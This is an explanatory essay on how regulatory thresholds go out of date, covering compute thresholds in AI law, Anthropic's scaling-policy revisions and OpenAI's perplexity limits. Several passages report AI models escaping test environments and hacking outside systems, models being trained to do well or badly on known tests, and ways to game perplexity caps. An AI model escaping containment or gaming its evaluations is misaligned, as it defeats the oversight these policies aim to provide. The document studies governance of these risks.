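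In 1989, OSHA concluded that hundreds of its limits were too weak. If we date the failure of the premise to that year, the revision lag for most of them is now 37 years. Nobody has a sound estimate of the deaths in that time. Multiplying 683 by the number of years would exaggerate the harm, because some exposures have fallen and many large companies follow stricter limits of their own. Workers at companies that aim only for the legal limit have not had the protection of those stricter limits.

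States can set stricter limits, and California has the longest list of them, but some of its limits are also old. In November 2026 a state board proposed cutting the limit for TCE from 25 parts per million, a quarter of the federal limit, to 0.24, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026). The state had set the old limit in 1988, before scientists confirmed that TCE causes cancer in people. The board calculated that a full career at 25 parts per million causes 106 cancers per 1,000 workers, and that the new limit would reduce this to one. It estimated that the change could prevent 376 cancers among the 3,582 Californians who work at businesses that handle TCE. That is an upper bound, because it assumes they all now breathe at least 25 parts per million.

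The EPA has bypassed OSHA's limits by regulating toxic substances under a separate law. In December 2024 it ordered a gradual ban on TCE, with an interim workplace limit of 0.2 parts per million for some of the uses allowed to continue. It later postponed parts of the rule while opponents challenged it in court. In July 2026 industry groups asked the two agencies to align their workplace chemical rules and remove duplicates, as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *Coalition Urges Single Federal Standard for Chemical Safety* (2026). The choice of limit would matter greatly for TCE, because OSHA's is 500 times as high as the EPA's.

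## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Like the 1971 limits on workplace chemicals, a limit on training compute can become too lenient. Developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer operations, so models below the limit become more capable. Developers' budgets also grow, so more models cross the limit every year, and a limit that is too lenient for one purpose can be too strict for another.

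### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns by predicting tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is about

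$$C=6ND.$$

A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations.

An auditor can check that figure against the hardware. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, would take 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour for each chip, the run would cost about $14 million, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost ten times as much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses comparing the two methods to verify what developers declare.

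### What each number triggers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as risky on other grounds, such as its test scores or how widely people use it.

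California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing how they manage catastrophic risk. According to LexBlog, the law defines this as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

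New York adopted most of California's provisions. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) noted in February that only a few companies and models might meet the revenue and compute thresholds. Illinois has since enacted its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three state laws are about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither the state laws nor the AI Act forbids training a model above the threshold, so a wrong threshold does less immediate damage than it did under the Delaney clause.

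### The premise in 2023

Both numbers date from late 2023. In October, President Biden ordered developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any known model had used. This figure was interim, to be used until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. In December, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, with a threshold close to the estimated training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California wrote the interim number into SB 53 later that year. OSHA's initial chemical limits became permanent in much the same way.

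Erben and colleagues explain why lawmakers would choose compute. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how models improve in a regular way as developers train them with more compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to check the amount without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Compute also costs money, so a threshold applies mainly to the developers with the most resources.

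Scaling laws still hold in that more compute produces a better model when the methods are the same. But a fixed threshold also depends on the methods staying roughly the same, and they haven't.

### How quickly the number loses its meaning

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the problem with a quantity called effective compute. If a new method lets developers reach the same capability with half the operations, its efficiency gain is 2, and

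$$\text{effective compute}=\text{efficiency gain}\times\text{training compute}.$$

Capability depends on effective compute, which accounts for improvements in training methods as well as the amount of compute used, but the laws count only training compute. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months. Over three years, four and a half halvings would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 23. A capability that once took 10²⁵ operations would then take about 4 × 10²³, which would cost a developer about $600,000 at the chip prices above.

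The eight-month figure comes from a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's estimate as 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this estimate with two others, which imply halving times of 6 and 7.5 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, and includes gains from training after the initial stage. It finds that efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year.

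A much faster estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the least training compute any model had used to reach each level of a capability index fell over time. The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today.

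| Estimate | Halving time | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 8.4 months | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ |
| Length of tasks completed | 6.6 months | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, median across levels | 2.9 months | 5.7 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 2 months | 1.6 × 10²³ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

The last figure is hard to believe, because it is less than a tenth of the compute that GPT-2, a far weaker model, is thought to have needed for training in 2019. The fast rates may hold for a year or so after a capability first appears and then slow down. They also measure how quickly followers catch up, and a follower can learn from a larger model's outputs without counting that model's compute in its own total. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how little compute the leaders could have used to build the first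 model with a given capability. They are more useful to a regulator who wants to know how soon other developers will have that capability.

Algorithmic progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put the gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ operations it may have been only 20-fold. At the scale developers had reached by 2023, the switch to the transformer architecture accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale. A halving time averages a few large jumps with long quieter periods, so legislators can't rely on it to predict when a threshold will need revising.

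### Capability that the total leaves out

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ operations training a large model, then uses its answers to train a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10²³ operations for the small model, which is well below both thresholds, though the small model may keep much of the large one's ability. Regulators could add the large model's compute to the total, but then even a company's weakest products might count as frontier models.

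In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that score well. Much of the computation goes into the attempts, which are inference, meaning that they involve running the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about one part training to four parts inference. At that ratio, a stage that takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations would spend 10²⁵ on changing the parameters, so counting the attempts can determine whether a model crosses the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues say the act's phrase "cumulative amount of computation" needs clarifying. They recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the released model's parameters, unless a listed exception applies.

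Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. If a model solves a difficult problem in 5 per cent of its attempts and a program can check the answers, 50 independent attempts give a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of at least one success, with no further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model can use more compute when it is run (at inference). These figures are illustrative, not measured. The paper also surveys existing compute thresholds and finds none that imposes a duty based on inference compute.

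Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone could therefore fine-tune a model for a dangerous task without noticeably changing its total training compute. The paper also quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

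### More models above 10²⁵

Erben and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, apparently in mid-2025, and the number has almost certainly grown since.

The count is also less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* notes that its coverage depends on what companies make public, and many publish no compute figures. Epoch AI used scores on standard tests to find language models that might exceed 10²⁵. This is reasonable, but it means inferring compute from capability, the reverse of the inference behind the legal threshold. As training becomes more efficient, some high-scoring models will have used less compute than observers expect.

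Whether 33 models is too many depends on what lawmakers want the threshold to do. If they want it to identify the most advanced models of the time, as the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, the Commission has a reason to raise it as training runs grow. But if they fear a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a model that had it in 2023 is still as dangerous now, even if a hundred others have it too. In that case, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. Regulators could therefore use the same evidence to argue for raising or lowering the threshold.

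### Frontier models below 10²⁶

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that some took considerably fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site. McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms, not just more compute, and that progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research.

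backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If even one did, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer under SB 53, but the duties specific to individual frontier models don't apply to its models below the threshold.

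Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He now thinks that several of them took less than 10²⁶. This weakens another part of the 2023 premise, that compute is hard to hide. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents, but it may not know how the customer divides them among training, experiments and serving users. Laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic.

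When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. In June 2026, less than six months after the law took effect, it began recommending 10²⁵ instead. By comparison, OSHA took eighteen years to conclude that hundreds of the limits on its starting list were too weak. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. A company's request for a stricter rule is more persuasive when the company expects to bear much of the burden, though disclosing this also lets Anthropic advertise its efficiency.

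McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ compute threshold had left one 2026 security incident outside California's SB 53. State officials were less specific, saying that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law also considers what kind of harm an incident causes or threatens, so lowering the compute threshold might not have made this one reportable.

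California's Government Operations Agency reviewed the law in a November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The report recommends that companies report more kinds of incidents, that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, and that independent testers examine models throughout development. Standards for every company would make the compute threshold less important, but could also burden the small developers the threshold was meant to spare.

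*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. A threshold that is too high is especially harmful in such a law because developers don't have to report on models below it, which leaves the state with less evidence that the threshold should come down. In this case, the evidence on compute came from a company that chose to publish it.

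The disclosure also complicates the case for raising the EU's threshold. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶ to shorten its list, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it, including some at the frontier.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect measure of danger. They see it as a first filter, which regulators can use before any testing to decide which models to examine. *Beyond Training* calls thresholds a useful way to pre-screen models, even though they do not govern what happens after training. Erben and colleagues regard compute as the best measure available before release, because the alternatives do worse on the features regulators need.

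A compute threshold is easy to apply. A developer that knows its model's size and the amount of training data can estimate in a minute, before committing any money, where the model falls relative to the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission at about that stage, when they commit resources to the initial training. A university team that cannot spend $14 million on computing can be fairly sure, without paying a lawyer, that the 10²⁵ threshold does not apply to it.

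Treating the threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it catches too many models. If it catches a harmless model, the next step is an evaluation, which takes the developer time and money but does not keep the model off the market. The answer is weaker when the filter misses a dangerous model, because nobody is then required to evaluate it. The AI Act partly addresses this gap by letting the Commission add models below the threshold. SB 53 has no similar route, so it depends more on setting the threshold correctly.

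A first filter should therefore be set low, but a lower threshold may cover small developers who were meant to be exempt. To keep covering the 2023 level of capability, the threshold would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ operations after three years at the eight-month rate, and the law would then cover runs costing about $600,000. Lawmakers could limit the burden by setting light requirements for developers just above the threshold, such as a short notice and an incident report, and reserving the expensive duties for models that later tests show to be dangerous.

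### Ways to adjust the threshold

The AI Act provides for updates to its threshold as technology changes, and Erben and colleagues propose a framework for making them. Regulators would review the threshold at regular intervals, and regulatory bodies and expert groups would assess developments between reviews. Regulators could check the threshold against the aim of covering the top 10 to 20 models. If it covers 40, it is probably too low, and if it misses a leading model, compute may no longer be the right measure.

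If regulators set the threshold at the compute of the fifteenth-largest model, a developer's legal position would depend on its rivals. A developer planning a large training run could not know whether the law would cover it without knowing what others were training, which companies usually keep secret. Regulators could publish a fixed number for each period, which would restore certainty but let the number go out of date between reviews. The law would also cover only the 15 largest models, even if 60 developers had learned to build models with a dangerous ability.

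Legislators could instead write a formula that lowers the threshold automatically as efficiency improves, but researchers disagree on the rate of improvement. Starting from 10²⁵, a halving time of 14.3 months would put the threshold at 5.6 × 10²⁴ after a year, while a halving time of two months would put it at 1.6 × 10²³. The second threshold would cover training runs about 35 times smaller than the first. If the formula used the wrong rate, the threshold's error would grow over time rather than stay fixed.

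### Other triggers

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, the number of operations used to train it matters little. But a developer can run the tests only once it has a model to test, by which time it has spent the money on training and may already be using the model internally. The results also depend on how hard the testers try. A test that gives a model one attempt may miss an ability that appears after fifty. Developers can also train models to do well or badly on a known test. AI companies base many of their own safety thresholds on capability tests.

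OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan also argues that laboratories could game the measure, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

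A spending threshold is easier for legislators to understand than a compute threshold written as an exponent. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined the two. For example, it would have covered fine-tuned models that took more than a set amount of computing power and cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices. Spending thresholds become outdated for the same reason as compute thresholds, and falling chip prices add to the problem. The bill would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year, so the cost threshold would normally have risen while the cost of building a given model was falling.

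A developer's revenue does not depend on how efficiently it trains models, and accountants already calculate it. An early draft of SB 53 included a revenue test to spare startups. Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million, one of several changes meant to answer the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A revenue test could cover a wealthy company that makes only harmless models and miss a new laboratory with rich investors and few customers that builds a dangerous one.

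A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, tries to deal with this by listing several signs of size: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, $500 million a year in AI research spending or revenue, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training compute above 10²⁶, a number that a commission could adjust. The measure also has a separate requirement about capability.

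The effect of combining triggers depends on whether a developer must meet all of them or only one. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds. A company with $400 million in revenue therefore avoids those duties even if its model exceeds the compute threshold, and a company with $50 billion in revenue avoids them if it has trained no model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If meeting either threshold were enough, the duties would apply to both companies, and to every large company whose models have never come near the frontier.

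## Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

A developer can count training compute before anyone knows what a model can do, but the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves mostly depend on the model's capabilities. These thresholds are part of if-then commitments, in which a company promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, the company will already have stated safeguards in place.

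Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the best-known part of its policy, a promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

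### The 2023 promise and the tests behind it

The policy paired levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Levels (ASLs). One capability level, in its current wording, covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The matching safeguards, ASL-3, include filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters). In a passage that Williams and Freund quote, Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company would pause if a model was about to reach a capability level before the matching safeguards were ready.

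Such a promise needs a test that shows when a model is near the level, and in 2023 Anthropic thought it could schedule these tests precisely. It would test whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. A model was to pass only if it would stay below the dangerous level even with six times the effective compute. Since the next test was due at four times, this left a safety margin of 6/4, or 1.5. The plan assumed that testers could predict from one model what a considerably stronger one could do.

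A year later Anthropic reported that its techniques could not make these predictions with confidence, and it dropped the sixfold figure. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving the tests, so it lengthened the interval between rounds to six months. The best tests changed too often for the board to approve them, so staff no longer had to run tests chosen in advance and instead had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold.

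In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the weapons risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy.

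On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached another of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company had chosen the right safety level for the model but that its process was "breaking down".

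### What version 3 changed and kept

Two weeks later Anthropic published version 3, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will keep its ASL-3 safeguards or better ones. Stricter safeguards for later levels are now mostly recommendations to the industry.

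For models that can automate AI research, for example, the recommendations call for security good enough to stop even state-backed thieves. At that level, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work, check its models for dangerous tendencies and publish what it finds.

Any promise to delay a model now depends on what rivals do. The first two rows of the table apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it.

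| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Delay promised? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all rivals with such models can contain the risk | Safeguards at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
| A rival has a much better safeguard at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
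| None of these | Its own plans and public reports | No, but it would "strongly consider" one |

Anthropic has not promised to delay anything if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. The old policy also had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax, but now it starts with weaker ones and will adopt stricter ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

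In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report also covers the riskiest models that the company uses only internally. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself on them. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create the same risk anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report.

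Anthropic keeps revising its threshold for automated research, which it concedes "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way AI can cross the threshold is by doubling the rate of progress. In April 2026, the company clarified that this means two years' progress in one, so if training inputs normally improve ninefold a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold, not 18-fold. In July, it revised the threshold again so that AI does not cross it by merely offsetting a slowdown elsewhere while overall progress stays constant.

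### Karnofsky's case against early commitments

Karnofsky thinks that Anthropic should never have seemed to promise a pause on its own. His argument has five steps:

1. A rigid commitment helps only if its authors foresee the future well enough to choose the right action. Otherwise it makes the right action harder.
2. The authors of the early policies overestimated what tests would show. They imagined a single line that a model would visibly cross. In practice there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can't show that the risk is low and can't convince anyone else that it is high.
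3. The safeguards for the next levels are out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years, and Karnofsky sees no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed thieves by then without something like a pause, possibly for years.
4. A pause by one company would probably not reduce the risk. Rivals would treat it as an opportunity, and governments would see a false alarm.
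5. Meanwhile, the threat of a pause distorts judgment. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

He concludes that companies should set public goals that are ambitious but achievable. His best evidence is that the old policy led many teams at Anthropic to work together on filters that resist "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to give forbidden answers. He believes the company would not have achieved this without the policy. The security goals worked less well. He worries that they drew effort towards protecting model weights and away from ordinary security improvements that would have helped against many threats.

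The third step is persuasive about security, since he can cite the research institute RAND, which says that its highest security level is currently impossible to achieve. The fourth is a political forecast that nobody has tested. The fifth describes a real problem. The Delaney clause put similar pressure on FDA scientists, who knew that finding that an additive caused cancer meant an automatic ban. But the problem has more than one possible remedy. A company can soften the consequence, as Anthropic did, or have someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

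### Mowshowitz's case that Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz accepts much of this and still holds Anthropic to account. His argument is about what the company owed to people who had believed it:

1. Anthropic called these rules commitments, and senior employees told doubters that the conditions for a pause were clear.
2. People relied on this when they decided whether to work for the company, support it or tolerate its building ever stronger models.
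3. Anthropic benefited from their trust and did not correct the impression.
4. It then withdrew the promise as the conditions for keeping it came closer.
5. It therefore broke a promise, and should pay for that in lost trust even if keeping the promise would have been a mistake.

Direct testimony supports the first step. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, wrote in a reply to Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Karnofsky says that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. He adds that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text said so. It is harder to show how many people made decisions because of the promise, or what they would otherwise have done.

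Mowshowitz and Karnofsky disagree less about the pause than about how hard it should be to withdraw a commitment. Mowshowitz does not ask Anthropic to stop just because it once said it would, and he gives it credit for announcing the change in advance. Karnofsky wants critics to judge each revision on its merits, without a presumption against loosening. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," he writes, but he does not think every policy should be hard to change. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the only thing enforcing the policy, and that if critics forgive every well-argued retreat, the next promise will not restrain anyone.

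This is the same problem as in the flood plain example. A company benefits from a promise as soon as people believe it, but has to keep it only later. By then employees have joined and rivals have caught up, so breaking the promise can look like the best choice. Defenders of the gold standard feared that a single breach would destroy a government's credibility, and in the 1930s it mostly did not. But leaving gold visibly helped the public that had relied on the promise, whereas the people who relied on Anthropic's promise wanted protection from its models and received more information instead.

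### New evidence and old incentives

The policy rested on three beliefs: that some AI abilities could be catastrophic, that tests would show in time when a model had them, and that one company could either build the safeguards or tolerate the delay of waiting for them. Nobody at Anthropic says the first belief has proved wrong.

The second has failed, at least in its 2023 form, and Anthropic conceded part of this in October 2024. If we date the failure to then, version 3 came sixteen months later, a very short delay compared with the other cases. The company never had to pause, so the harm in that time was mostly misdirected effort and pressure on the people judging the risks. Only insiders have described that harm, and nobody has measured it. The rule changed because of a campaign that Karnofsky began inside the company in February 2025, and the board then approved the change.

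But unclear tests do not by themselves justify dropping a pause. A cautious company could treat an unclear result as a positive one, as Anthropic did when it switched on ASL-3. Anthropic could do this because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, but the safeguards for the next level would not be.

The third belief is harder to classify. Karnofsky writes that even in 2023 he thought one company could not keep its weights from state-backed thieves if powerful AI arrived soon, but he expected companies to "figure something out". Habryka says he warned Anthropic's staff about the same security problem and that they dismissed him. For anyone who already knew about it, the commitment was badly drafted from the start. The new information since then is that powerful AI seems to be arriving soon.

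The behaviour of rivals had also been foreseen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discussed it in 2023 in its first post on these policies. The post suggested that a developer who went ahead because of its rivals should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe. Yet Anthropic gives this collective action problem as the reason for its new approach, while acknowledging that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

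A precommitment is supposed to hold under this kind of competitive pressure. Still, a company has good reason to make it conditional, because a pause that only lets a careless rival take the lead may make the world less safe. The ban on building in a flood plain does not have this weakness, since one town's empty plain is no more likely to flood when the next town builds. Anthropic could have stated the condition as prominently in 2023 as it does now.

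### What an outsider can check

Outsiders would have trouble telling a company's rule that has outlived its evidence from one that has become inconvenient. In May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Its public explanation was that the danger came from large numbers of people misusing a model, which a jailbreak was more likely to make possible than a theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. Karnofsky later wrote that stopping such employees would have been "an unrealistic goal" in the time available. Both explanations can be true, but an outsider who saw only one would attribute the change to new evidence or to a deadline, depending on which explanation they saw.

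The February 2026 Risk Report also relies substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's own test suites and its internal monitoring for signs of accelerating research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions, but an ordinary reader could not ask them. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version, though the trust can request a review at other times. Williams and Freund warn that the company will in effect be "grading its own homework". They first criticized the rewrite but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

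Outsiders can still check whether the company reported that a premise had failed before it changed the rule, and whether people with nothing to gain agree that it failed. The testing problem passes both checks, since Anthropic disclosed it in 2024 and Mowshowitz, a critic of the rewrite, saw it too. The argument about rivals does not pass in the same way, because it was already familiar when Anthropic made the promise.

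Outsiders can also look at who has the power to change the rule. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The policy gives no outside body the power to refuse a change that seems merely convenient.

### Rivals' conduct in other companies' frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also expect to revise their frameworks, and both took rivals' behaviour into account before Anthropic's rewrite. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and remain more protective than the rival.

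The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. OpenAI's clause is easier to check because it lists the conditions in advance and requires a public announcement, though OpenAI still decides whether it has met them.

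### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that would avoid two of the weaknesses in Anthropic's first policy. They would rest on a number rather than a disputed test, and they would apply to every leading developer. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by perplexity, which is a way of expressing pretraining loss. If *pᵢ* is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *n* tokens

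$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i.$$

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, where a lower figure means better prediction, but he does not know what they will be. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set the next limit. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that their plan would require safeguards before each increase in capability.

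In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. Kaplan replied to Pachocki for Anthropic on December 4. He published its figures, offered to work on shared measures, and agreed that perplexity helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which other measures would have to offset. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic warned laboratories could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train models. They could also get more out of reinforcement learning, which loss does not reflect. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

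A perplexity limit would therefore go out of date too. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, a perplexity cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Progress under a real cap might be faster than that, because developers would put more effort into improving whatever the cap didn't limit.

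Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the negated sum in the formula is 150 for both. If one model splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, they score 0.75 and 0.60. Only the second would cross a limit of 0.68. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem.

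Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any limit. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Any better training methods that developers found while the cap held could also produce a sudden leap in capability when the cap ended or a developer broke it. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think a delay is worthwhile and developers could improve a flawed standard over time.

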